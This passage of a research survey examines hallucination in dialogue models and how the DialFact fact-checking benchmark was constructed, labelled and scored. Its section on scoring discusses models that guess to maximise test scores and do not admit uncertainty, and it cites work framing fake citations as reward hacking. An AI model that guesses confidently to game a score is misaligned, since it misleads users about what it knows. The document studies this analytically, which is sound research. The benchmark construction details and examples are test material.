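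Rashkin and colleagues also trained T5 on only the roughly 12,000 replies, out of 73,571, that passed all three checks. On familiar topics, the entailment model accepted 91.9% of this model's output, compared with 89.0% with tokens and 45.1% with neither method. Because the same entailment model had helped to choose the training replies and set the tokens, all these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

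Dziri and colleagues retested the tokens a year later with human judges. T5 trained on the original conversations hallucinated in 44.2% of its replies with tokens and 55.8% without. The benefit was much smaller than in the AIS study, where tokens more than doubled T5's pass rate. The studies used different conversations and scoring rules, so it is more certain that tokens help than how much they help. Training T5 on FaithDial without tokens reduced hallucination further, to 23.2%, and adding tokens lowered it only slightly more, to 20.8%.

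These retests used models of the same generation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work as recent as 2025 in which search or retrieval reduced hallucination, so that finding does not rest on Shuster and colleagues alone. It also cites Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that further training on facts new to a model can lower its hallucination rate at first and raise it later. Training data evidently still matters, though in that experiment the increase came from unfamiliar facts rather than from conversational replies written by wizards.

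An instruction in the prompt to use only the supplied document is the closest thing today to a control token. Every prompt in FACTS Grounding contains such an instruction, so we cannot tell from the benchmark's scores how much it helps.

### Memory against the supplied text

A model may also answer from memory even when it has the right passage. To test this, researchers give it a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, if the passage says Hershey's headquarters are in Chicago and the model replies "Hershey, Pennsylvania", it has answered from memory instead of using the passage.

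Recent models mostly follow the text they are given when the test is simple. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), five models received a single source, and nothing in the prompt led them to recall the competing answer from training. Four of them followed the source in 94% to 100% of cases.

Models rely more on memory in harder tasks. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that require knowledge with tasks that don't. On every kind of task that required knowledge, all the models performed worse when the required answer contradicted what they had learned. They also relied on memory more when the passage was less plausible. Relying on memory in such cases is often sensible, since an implausible passage is often wrong, but a system that must report its source faithfully should not do it.

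Plausibility also affects the experiments. Some researchers create a conflict by swapping one name for another in an existing passage, which can leave it incoherent. *Three Regimes* contrasts this with work by Xie and colleagues (2024), who wrote fluent false passages and found that models followed them 96% of the time. Tests that use clumsy swaps may therefore underestimate how often models would follow an ordinary document.

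Text can also interfere with a model's memory. *Three Regimes* describes an experiment on six models by Cheng and colleagues (2024, not the FACTS group). A model might correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight* when asked directly, but fail when the question follows an unrelated passage, such as one about medieval poetry. When a passage preceded a question they could otherwise answer, the models did not use the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. This may partly explain why extra passages hurt FiD-RAG, although Shuster and colleagues did not examine the cause.

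Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that settle the conflict. Yu and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, favour the supplied text and others favour memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly. Adjusting a single head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model faithful to the supplied text.

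These experiments show by intervention that a model's memory can override a source. Such overriding probably explains only a small share of the unsupported claims in dialogue, because few of those in BEGIN contradicted the source. A model that adds the year Hershey was founded to a sentence about the company's headquarters may well be drawing on memory, but the experiments would not detect this because the year doesn't conflict with the source. They also mostly use single questions, whereas in a conversation the model's own earlier errors become part of its input.

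### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues ask why models guess when they could admit that they don't know. Their explanation covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, and the tests that developers use afterwards. They define hallucination as a plausible falsehood, so their theory concerns whether a claim is true rather than whether a source supports it.

The argument about pretraining compares writing with judging. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and use the model to sort them: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly, because it is giving too much probability to errors or too little to valid statements. In symbols:

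err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of statements it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If |V|/|E| is small too, at least about 20% of the output will be wrong for a model that sorts 10% of statements wrongly.

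Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. For these, Kalai and colleagues derive that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that the set of plausible statements is finite, and that each statement is either valid or invalid. The rule about birthdays also assumes that the facts are random and independent, with only one way to write each. Real training data contain mistakes, which should lead to more hallucination. But the result applies only to calibrated models, and later training often changes calibration. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from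 a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

They argue that hallucination survives later training because of how tests award points. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is better even at p = 0.01.

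Now subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. The average score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of three points (the 2025 paper misprints it as two). The table shows the average score for an answer at different levels of confidence.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
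|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic holds if every response is right, wrong or an abstention and the model knows the scoring rule. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", including nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined. Retrieval does not change the incentive to guess, because a system still scores better by guessing when its search finds nothing useful. FACTS Grounding tests faithfulness but has a similar weakness, because evasive and unsupported replies both fail.

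It is harder to show that this scoring makes models guess. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. They first applied a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5 fell from 49% correct to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When each error lost a point, however, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

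They then left the safeguard out and stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a stated penalty of one point, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of three and nine points, they all scored below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

Kalai and colleagues found that stating a penalty changes how often current models guess, but they changed the instructions, not the training. It is therefore still an inference that accuracy tests taught the models to guess. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare them. OpenAI accepts in its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations" and argues only that they encourage guessing.

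*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the explanation altogether. It argues that a model cannot prefer guessing to silence, because it has no mechanism for withholding an answer and simply computes the next token. This is true of the mechanism, but "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training can make it more or less likely. The four models in the SimpleQA experiment abstained more as the penalty rose. Models can learn to do so in dialogue too: on 200 questions that the source could not answer, a version of T5 trained on FaithDial responded appropriately 83.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a version trained on the original replies. (The two also used different training methods, so the data may not account for the whole gap.)

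A more telling criticism of Kalai and colleagues' theory is that it does not separate ignorance from the incentive to guess, either or both of which can cause a wrong answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest response to each is different, so a difference in its behaviour would be hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

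## How DialFact was built and what its labels mean

Researchers who study hallucination often pay people to judge replies, which is slow and expensive. An automatic checker would be faster, but measuring its accuracy requires many conversational claims that people have already judged. Gupta and colleagues built DialFact for this purpose. It contains 22,245 claims, each of which is the last turn of a conversation and comes with evidence from Wikipedia and a verdict. Researchers still use DialFact. For example, Park and Zubiaga (2026) used it in *BiCon-Gate* to test whether rewriting chatty claims in plainer language makes them easier to check.

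### Four outcomes for the last turn

The checker receives a conversation u₁, …, uₙ and judges the last turn, uₙ. It first decides whether the turn is verifiable, meaning it contains at least one factual claim that Wikipedia could confirm or contradict. It then looks for evidence in Wikipedia and gives one of FEVER's three verdicts: Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Information (NEI).

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the task with a conversation about Ireland. The first turn in this table is theirs and the other three are invented.

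| Last turn | Verifiable? | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Isn't it somewhere in north Pacific?" | Yes | Ireland is in the North Atlantic | Refuted |
| "It's an island in the North Atlantic." | Yes | Ireland is in the North Atlantic | Supported |
| "Most people who visit once go back within five years." | Yes | Nothing on repeat visits | NEI |
| "I'd love to go there one day!" | No | None possible | NEI |

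DialFact labels all non-verifiable turns NEI, because no evidence could confirm or contradict a wish or a personal taste. This keeps the number of verdicts at three, but it means NEI covers two very different kinds of reply. The remark about repeat visits is an unsupported factual claim, and a system that made it would be hallucinating. The wish to visit Ireland is harmless, at least from a human speaker. Counting unsupported factual claims in DialFact therefore requires both the verifiability label and the verdict.

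Many turns mix facts with small talk, and DialFact gives each whole turn one verdict. *Automated Fact-Checking in Dialogue* (Chamoun, Saeidi and Vlachos, 2023) includes an example from the test set in which one speaker asks who John Grisham is. The reply calls him a bestselling writer, attorney, politician and activist who is best known for legal thrillers, and adds that his books are awesome. Human annotators labeled the reply Supported despite the praise at the end. A single false detail would have made the whole turn Refuted.

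Questions can also count as claims. In another test claim, a speaker asks whether the other person has ever tried rhythmic gymnastics, trampolining and tumbling "or any other FIG disciplines" (FIG is the international gymnastics federation). The question presupposes that these three are FIG disciplines, which Wikipedia confirms, so the claim is labeled Supported. Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution, by contrast, excludes such presuppositions.

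DialFact's annotators, like FEVER's, can use any sentence in Wikipedia as evidence, not just the text the system received. Their verdicts therefore show whether a response is true according to Wikipedia more than whether it is faithful to its source.

### How machines produced false claims

DialFact's conversations come from the validation and test portions of *Wizard of Wikipedia*. The wizards' replies could not fill all three categories, because the wizards wrote from Wikipedia sentences and had little reason to contradict them. So Gupta and colleagues made new last turns for the same conversations, some by machine and some by hand, to imitate what dialogue systems and people say.

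They used four automatic methods. The simplest is negation, in which a set of rules inserts a word such as "not" into a reply. Applied to the wizard's remark about Hershey, it would yield the claim that the company's headquarters are not in Hershey, Pennsylvania. (This and the other Hershey examples are invented.)

The second method swaps words. A program finds the names in a reply and replaces one with another of the same type, such as a person or a place, so Hershey, Pennsylvania might become Pittsburgh. Some replacements come from the conversation or the articles shown to the wizard, so they suit the topic. Others come from a tool that finds names used in similar contexts. The program also swaps adjectives for their opposites, which it looks up in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. A claim about the oldest chocolate company in a state could then be about the newest.

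The third method, mask-and-fill, makes larger changes:

1. A model blanks out the words in a reply that carry its factual content, leaving something like "Hershey's ___ is located in ___".
2. T5, which Gupta and colleagues had trained to restore missing words in wizard replies with the help of the source sentence, fills the blanks.
3. At this stage, T5 does not get the right source sentence. It gets no evidence at all, or a sentence chosen at random from the articles shown to the wizard, or a sentence about something similar, such as another chocolate company.

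The result usually reads well and fits the conversation, but its details come from the wrong source or from the model's memory. Chamoun and colleagues print a test claim, labeled Refuted, that looks like a product of this method, though they do not give its origin: "Accounting is the reading and listening of medical information. It seems like serious stuff!" The grammar and the closing remark would suit a genuine reply, and only the content words are wrong.

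In the fourth method, a model writes a whole new reply. Gupta and colleagues trained BlenderBot to answer as the wizard does, from a source sentence and the conversation, and then gave it the same kinds of wrong or empty evidence as T5. They also made its word choice highly random, which encourages unexpected names and facts. Of the four methods, this comes closest to the way a real system hallucinates, but the researchers still chose conditions meant to cause errors.

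People had to label every claim after it was generated, because none of these methods determines the verdict. A swap can produce a true statement by chance, and BlenderBot's output can also happen to be correct.

### Keeping the claims that confused existing checkers

The four methods produced more claims than Gupta and colleagues could use. They removed near-duplicates and clumsy sentences, and then ranked the remaining claims for each conversation by difficulty. To do this, they ran several existing models on every claim, including a FEVER-style verifier and Kim and colleagues' checker for colloquial claims, and measured how uncertain each model was. The measure was entropy:

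H = −Σ p(label) × log p(label)

If a checker gives the three verdicts probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. Gupta and colleagues added up the entropies from all the models and kept the four claims with the highest totals.

This makes the test harder only by favoring claims that leave checkers undecided. The procedure tends to discard claims that fool checkers completely, because a checker that is 98% sure of the wrong verdict also has an entropy of 0.11. A claim may leave checkers undecided because it is hard, which is useful in a test, or because it is ambiguous, in which case people will disagree about it too. The ranking does not distinguish hard claims from ambiguous ones.

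The selection also puts some checkers at a disadvantage. A model that helped choose the claims is tested on a set picked partly because that model was uncertain about them. The uncertainty of newer models played no part in the selection, so some of the gap between old and new checkers on the machine-made claims may come from how the claims were chosen.

### Claims written to a set label

For the other part of DialFact, crowdworkers read a conversation and a set of Wikipedia sentences, then wrote a reply that made a factual claim and matched an assigned label. For the Refuted label, they wrote a claim that the evidence contradicts. Workers were instructed to avoid words such as "not" in these claims, because a checker could otherwise learn to treat negation as a sign of falsehood.

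A second worker then labelled the claim. If this label differed from the assigned one, a third worker labelled it, and Gupta and colleagues dropped the claim if the third label also differed from the assigned one. So for every written claim in DialFact, at least one worker other than its writer chose the label the writer intended. This is a sensible safeguard against careless writing, but it also removes borderline claims, which real conversations contain.

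Another drawback of writing to a label is that it may not produce the same kinds of mistakes a model makes. The worker starts with an intended error and looks for a way to phrase it, whereas a model that hallucinates is usually just continuing the conversation.

### How annotators chose evidence and verdicts

Before labelling began, a program assembled candidate evidence for each claim. It collected names and noun phrases from the claim, the conversation, the original wizard reply and the titles of the articles the wizard had seen. It looked these up in Wikipedia, took the opening sentences of the pages it found, and ranked them by two measures of similarity to the claim. It then combined the best sentences from both rankings and added the wizard's original source sentence if it was missing.

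Three workers annotated each machine-made claim, one per round. Each worker decided whether the claim was verifiable, marked the relevant evidence sentences and chose a verdict. If the evidence was not enough to decide, the worker had to search Wikipedia and add better sentences. In the first round, workers also repaired claims that did not fit the conversation or rejected them as incoherent. The final verdict is the majority vote, and the final evidence is every sentence that any worker marked.

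Even NEI claims usually come with evidence, because workers added the most closely related sentences they could find. Gupta and colleagues also attached the wizard's original source sentence to some NEI claims, which are marked with a flag in the released data files. Without such sentences, a checker could identify NEI claims by their empty evidence lists.

The files also record whether each claim was generated or written and whether it is factual or personal. They do not record which method generated a claim, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether a checker does better on negations than on BlenderBot's replies.

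According to Park and Zubiaga, the evidence matches a copy of Wikipedia from August 2019. Some facts may have changed since then, so a checker that searches today's Wikipedia could be marked wrong for answers that are now correct.

### The size of each category

The released data consist of a validation set for tuning a checker and a test set for scoring it. Park and Zubiaga counted the claims in each.

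| | Supported | Refuted | NEI, verifiable | NEI, not verifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 3,342 | 3,363 | 1,986 | 1,745 | 10,436 |
| Test | 3,939 | 3,935 | 2,546 | 1,389 | 11,809 |

The test set has 3,935 NEI claims of both kinds combined, so the three verdicts are almost equal in number. A checker that always gave the same verdict would be right about a third of the time.

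The split between verifiable and non-verifiable turns is far less even. In the test set, 88% of the claims are verifiable, so a program that labelled every turn verifiable would be 88% accurate. Plain accuracy is therefore a poor score for the first step of the task. Personal remarks make up 47% of the NEI claims in the validation set but 35% in the test set, so a checker tuned on the validation set will be tested on a smaller share of them.

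On average, a test claim follows 4.3 earlier turns and has 1.3 pieces of evidence. Across both sets, 42.1% of claims contain at least one pronoun. For example, one claim is that "he" was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis at 13. A reader needs the conversation to know that "he" is Elvis Presley.

### How far annotators agreed

Gupta and colleagues report agreement on the verdicts as a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for the written claims and 0.58 for the generated ones. Both scores fall between the 0.41 for the first version of BEGIN and the roughly 0.7 for the revised version, though the label sets differ. Agreement may be lower on the generated claims because selection by entropy favoured ambiguous ones. The written claims also had an advantage because each was written with a particular verdict in mind.

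Agreement on whether a claim is verifiable was only 0.49, partly because of borderline cases like the statement that Guns N' Roses was the greatest rock band of all time. This disagreement seldom affects the verdict. An annotator who calls the statement an opinion must label it NEI, and one who tries to check it will probably find that Wikipedia doesn't settle it and also choose NEI. The disagreement does affect the first step of the task, where a checker can be marked wrong for an answer that many people would accept.

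Confusing Refuted with NEI changes the verdict, and Gupta and colleagues report that the two are hard to tell apart. In another example printed by Chamoun and colleagues, a speaker is asked whether the Guns N' Roses album *Appetite for Destruction* was well received and replies that it reached number five on the Billboard 200 two years after its release. The evidence puts it at number one a year after its release, and the human verdict is Refuted. Most people would read it that way, but an album can top the chart one year and be at number five the next, so the evidence contradicts the claim only if "reached" refers to the album's highest position.

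Annotators can also apply the Supported label loosely. The evidence printed for the Grisham claim calls him a novelist known for "popular legal thrillers" but does not contain the word "bestselling". An annotator who had only that sentence and applied Rashkin and colleagues' rule strictly would have to reject the reply.

Some errors come from the search for evidence. Neither the program nor the workers could read all of Wikipedia, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes missed relevant sentences. This affects NEI most. Supported and Refuted labels rest on evidence that a worker found, but a worker who finds none cannot be sure that none exists. Some claims labelled NEI could therefore probably be settled by a page that nobody checked, and a search system that found that page would get no credit for it.

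Nobody seems to have published an error rate for DialFact's labels alone. The closest figure comes from *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), which compared automatic checkers on DialFact and ten other datasets. It used 8,689 verifiable DialFact claims, counting Supported as consistent with the evidence and the other two labels as inconsistent. *TRUE* reports wrong labels in 10 of 100 random examples inspected from across the datasets. It also reports wrong labels in 35 of 80 examples where all three of its best checkers disagreed with the label, which suggests that a label is often wrong when several good checkers contradict it.

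*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in 14 other fact-checking benchmarks. Of 1,749 examples, 117 (6.7%) had wrong labels and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. These are minimum figures, because people inspected only examples where a language model's verdict differed from the label. After Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a small specialized checker called MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth.

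If DialFact's labels are about as reliable, small differences between checkers mean little. With 11,809 test claims, chance alone can shift a checker's accuracy by about one point either way. Wrong labels could easily have a larger effect, particularly if one checker interprets wording as the annotators did, such as by treating "reached" as "peaked at".

### Whether the wording gives the verdict away

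When people and programs produce false claims on purpose, they can leave traces. If most of the claims with "did not" in them were Refuted, a checker could score well without looking at the evidence. Gupta and colleagues tested for this with bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words. For each bigram w and verdict l, they calculated the local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log[p(l | w) / p(l)]

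Here p(w, l) is the share of all claims that contain the bigram and have that verdict, p(l | w) is the share of claims with the bigram that have the verdict, and p(l) is the share of all claims that have it. If a third of all claims are Refuted and a third of those with "was born" are Refuted, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the bigram does not help predict whether a claim is Refuted.

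The bigrams that scored highest for Refuted were mostly about the topics of the conversations, with no obvious negations, and many also scored highly for the other verdicts. This is reassuring about common phrases, but the measure gives little weight to rare ones. If "did not" appeared in 1% of claims and 60% of these were Refuted, its score would be 0.0035. A phrase that appeared in only 0.1% of claims, all of them Refuted, would score 0.0011, less than a third as much. Gupta and colleagues did find that phrases such as "did not" indicated Refuted more often in the written claims than in the generated ones, even though the writers were told to avoid them.

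They also gave a checker the claims without any evidence. It chose the right verdict 33.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Because DialFact has no human-labelled training set, this mainly shows that clues learned from other data don't help. A model trained on DialFact's own validation claims might pick up clues specific to that dataset.

Shared wording between a claim and its evidence can give a checker another kind of clue. Chamoun and colleagues point out that DialFact's claims often reuse the evidence's wording because they were made from the same Wikipedia passages. Their checker did worse when they used a program to rewrite the claims in more formal English, which they attribute mainly to mistakes in the rewriting and partly to the loss of shared words. In one case, the program changed "the thinnest" to "thin" in a claim about brown hair. The evidence says that brown hair is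 thicker than fair hair but thinner than red, so it refutes the original claim but doesn't clearly refute the rewritten one.

Honovich and colleagues tested how well shared wording alone separates Supported claims from unsupported ones. They scored each claim by how many words it shared with its evidence. In DialFact, a random Supported claim scored higher than a random unsupported one 72.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On BEGIN the figure was 86.4%. Word overlap is probably less informative in DialFact because a negation or a swapped name leaves most of the original words in place, so many false claims overlap with the evidence almost as much as true ones do.

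### Why DialFact cannot give a hallucination rate

About two thirds of DialFact's test claims are not Supported. This is coincidentally close to the 62.0% of human replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* that Dziri and colleagues found wholly or partly hallucinated. Dziri and colleagues counted faults in a random sample of natural replies, whereas Gupta and colleagues decided how many claims of each kind they wanted, and often how those claims should go wrong.

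They made this choice because they wanted a difficult, varied test, and because ordinary conversations contain too few contradictions to show whether a checker can recognize one. The model replies in BEGIN, for example, included hardly any.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FineDialFact*, chose the other approach. They had several language models reply to existing conversations without asking for mistakes, mixed in replies from the original datasets, and split the replies into 1,000 short statements for people to judge. The result was 381 Supported, 97 Refuted and 522 NEI. These errors are more natural, but 97 Refuted statements are few to measure with. If a checker catches 80% of them, its true rate could be about eight points higher or lower. With DialFact's 3,935 Refuted claims, the margin is just over one point. (FineDialFact does not supply a hallucination rate for the models either,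 because of the replies it mixed in.)

The balance of labels also affects what a good score means. If a hypothetical checker flagged 80% of unsupported replies and wrongly flagged 10% of supported ones, 94% of its warnings would be correct on DialFact's test set, where two thirds of the claims are not Supported. If the same checker were used on a system that made an unsupported claim in one reply out of 20, only about 30% of its warnings would be correct, because supported replies would far outnumber unsupported ones.

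That calculation assumes the checker is equally good at spotting real and manufactured errors, which may not be true. Chamoun and colleagues warn that DialFact is partly artificial, covers limited domains and uses only Wikipedia as its reference, so a checker that does well on it may not do well on other conversations. A current model is more likely to get a date slightly wrong in a long, otherwise accurate reply than to define accounting as the reading of medical information, and a checker that catches the bad definition may well miss the wrong date.

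## How well models judge DialFact claims when given the right evidence

Gupta and colleagues tested automatic checkers on each step of the DialFact task separately. In one set of tests of the verdict step, they gave the checkers gold evidence, the sentences that human annotators had marked for each claim. These checkers didn't have to search for evidence, so their errors come from misjudging the claim or from a wrong label in the dataset.

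### Telling facts from personal remarks

The checker must first decide whether a turn contains anything to check. Gupta and colleagues tried three simple methods. One measures how many words the turn shares with the closest evidence sentence, ignoring punctuation and very common words. Another uses DNLI, an entailment model trained on chat, and takes a high probability of "neutral" as a sign that the turn is only personal. The third adds the two scores.

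| Method | Accuracy | F1, verifiable | F1, non-verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "verifiable" | 88.2% | 93.8 | 0 |
| Random guess | 50.0% | 64.2 | 19.2 |
| Word overlap | 79.4% | 88.1 | 33.8 |
| DNLI | 82.1% | 89.9 | 37.1 |
| Word overlap and DNLI | 82.8% | 90.2 | 39.1 |

The top row follows from DialFact's mix of claims and is not from the paper. Always answering "verifiable" is more accurate than any of the three methods, but it never finds the personal remarks that this step is meant to detect.

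F1 on the non-verifiable turns shows this failure. Like Knowledge F1, it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is the share of flagged turns that really are non-verifiable, and recall is the share of non-verifiable turns that the method flags. The best method scored 39.1. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it found roughly 650 of the 1,389 non-verifiable turns and wrongly flagged about 1,300 factual ones. A system that used this method to decide which turns to fact-check would skip about one in eight factual turns.

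The turns it skipped may well include some of the worst hallucinations. A personal remark and a claim that most visitors return to Ireland within five years both share few words with anything in Wikipedia, so word overlap doesn't reliably distinguish them. Some of the other errors are debatable because the annotators often disagreed about what counts as verifiable.

### Choosing a verdict

Gupta and colleagues compared how well five checkers trained on existing datasets and one of their own, Aug-WoW, judge claims. All six are small by current standards and belong to the same family as BERT, a language model from 2018.

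| Checker | Training data | Accuracy with gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 27,948 conversations, labelled for whether a speaker contradicts earlier turns | 37.8% |
| DNLI | 310,110 pairs of sentences from chat, many about the speakers' own lives | 43.3% |
| VitaminC | FEVER, plus claims paired with Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit | 57.6% |
| CorefBERT-Colloquial | FEVER claims rewritten in a chatty style, in a model designed to follow pronouns | 61.4% |
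| Colloquial | The same chatty FEVER claims, in an ordinary BERT model | 63.5% |
| Aug-WoW | The chatty FEVER claims, then machine-made examples from *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 69.2% |

A program that always gave the same verdict would score about 33%. DECODE and DNLI did little better, although both were trained on conversations. They were trained to judge whether a speaker is consistent, not to check a claim against an encyclopedia. In DNLI's training data, "I'm a manager" contradicts "I'm a doctor" because one person is unlikely to say both. DECODE also has only two labels, so it cannot give all three verdicts.

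The VitaminC and Colloquial models were both trained to check facts, but only Colloquial was trained on conversational claims. It scores about six points higher, which suggests that such training helps, though the two also use different base models.

### How Aug-WoW learned without human labels

Aug-WoW starts as the Colloquial checker and then trains on about 126,000 more examples. Gupta and colleagues made these automatically, using some of the same methods that produced DialFact's claims:

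- **Supported:** 46,934 wizard replies, each with the sentence the wizard had clicked. The word-overlap method removed replies that seemed to contain no facts.
- **Refuted:** 38,895 wizard replies altered by negation or by swapping names and adjectives.
- **NEI:** 40,000 examples, some of them replies paired with unrelated evidence and the rest replies that BlenderBot wrote from random evidence.

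Nobody checked these labels, and many must be wrong, because Aug-WoW is trained to treat the wizards' replies as Supported, while the 2022 audit found that the source fully supported only about a third of them. The NEI examples are also easier than DialFact's because their evidence is unrelated to the claim, which is simple to recognize, whereas DialFact's annotators attached the most relevant sentences they could find. This may be one reason Aug-WoW did worst on NEI claims, which it most often confused with Refuted ones.

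Gupta and colleagues chose not to train on DialFact's validation claims, which people had labelled, because a model might then "solve the dataset instead of the task", for example by picking up the habits of DialFact's writers. But Aug-WoW's training examples were made with the same methods as many of the test claims (negation, swaps and BlenderBot replies), so it could have learned the patterns those methods produce instead.

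The results for machine-generated and human-written claims help to rule this out.

| Checker | Generated claims | Written claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common verdict | 41.5% | 49.1% |
| DNLI | 50.9% | 34.8% |
| VitaminC | 48.9% | 60.8% |
| Colloquial | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Aug-WoW | 63.9% | 74.2% |

Aug-WoW beat the Colloquial checker by 9.5 points on claims that people wrote, but by only 2.6 points on generated claims. Its extra training therefore taught it something more general than how to recognize machine-made errors, since that skill should have helped most on the generated claims. It may simply have learned what conversations in *Wizard of Wikipedia* are like.

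Chamoun and colleagues found that Aug-WoW scored 61.0% on FEVER's stand-alone claims, compared with 79.8% for a checker trained on FEVER alone.

Gupta and colleagues write that all the models did worse on generated claims than on written ones. They expected this because they had kept the generated claims that most confused existing checkers. DNLI, however, did better on the generated claims, possibly because of the mix of verdicts. Only 19% of the generated claims are Refuted, compared with 49% of the written ones, so a checker that seldom answers Refuted would lose far more points on the written claims.

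These scores can be compared with how often the annotators agreed with each other. Given the mix of verdicts, their alphas of 0.68 and 0.58 imply that two people would choose the same verdict for about 80% of written claims and 73% of generated ones. Aug-WoW matched the final label for 74.2% of written claims and 63.9% of generated ones. It was less reliable than a person, but its scores were much closer to the human agreement rates than to 100%.

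### What changes the score

Removing the evidence lowers Aug-WoW's accuracy the most. A version trained and tested on claims alone got 33.2% right, which is no better than chance, so all of Aug-WoW's advantage over guessing depends on the evidence.

The conversation matters much less. Aug-WoW normally reads the last two turns before the claim, and without them its accuracy fell only from 69.2% to 68.1%. The drop is surprisingly small, given that 42% of DialFact's claims contain a pronoun. Gold evidence probably reveals whom the pronoun refers to. If the claim is that "he" was born in Tupelo and the evidence is a sentence about Elvis Presley's birth, a checker can assume that "he" is Elvis without reading the conversation. The test is therefore a poor measure of whether a checker can work out whom a reply is about.

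A larger BERT model raised Aug-WoW's accuracy to 70.9% in the paper's results, although its text says that no model exceeded 70%. With retrieved evidence, the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

Excluding personal remarks lowers VitaminC's accuracy from 57.6% to 52.7% but hardly changes Aug-WoW's, which is 69.7% without them. These figures imply that VitaminC correctly labeled about 94% of personal remarks as NEI, while Aug-WoW did so for only about 65% and treated the rest as facts that Wikipedia could confirm or contradict.

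Gupta and colleagues also merged Refuted and NEI into a single category, "not supported", because annotators had trouble separating them. Aug-WoW's accuracy rose to 80.6%, but its lead over a program that always gives the most common answer shrank from about 36 points to 14, because always answering "not supported" would score 66.6%. DNLI (48.1%) and DECODE (65.4%) scored below that baseline.

Aug-WoW was wrong on 30.8% of claims with three verdicts and 19.4% when Refuted and NEI were merged, so over a third of its errors came from confusing those two verdicts. The other errors matter more to someone checking a dialogue system, because in those cases Aug-WoW accepted an unsupported claim or rejected a supported one.

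### Shared words and stray opinions

Gupta and colleagues show four claims with each checker's verdict. In one example, a speaker asks which two sports make up the biathlon, and the other replies that biathlon combines them "into one event called the cross country ski race." Annotators labeled the reply Refuted because, according to the evidence, biathlon combines cross-country skiing and rifle shooting. DNLI and both Colloquial checkers labeled it Supported.

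Gupta and colleagues blame word overlap. The claim and the evidence share "biathlon", "combine" and "cross country", but the claim wrongly uses the name of one of the two sports for the whole event. Aug-WoW correctly answered Refuted.

Aug-WoW, DECODE and both Colloquial checkers wrongly labeled a claim about the musician Dave Grohl as Refuted. The speaker says they also listened to Them Crooked Vultures, another group that Grohl was part of, and adds, "It was not one of his best groups." The human verdict is Supported because the only checkable fact is that Grohl was in the group, and according to the evidence he was its drummer and co-founder.

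Here the checkers seem to have applied the "not" in the speaker's opinion to the fact before it. Aug-WoW's training could have encouraged this, because many of its Refuted examples were true statements with a "not" inserted. FEVER's annotators also made false claims by negation, which could explain why the Colloquial checkers made the same mistake. Rerunning the checkers without the opinion would test this explanation, but Gupta and colleagues do not report doing so. DNLI got the claim right, but it answered Supported for all four examples.

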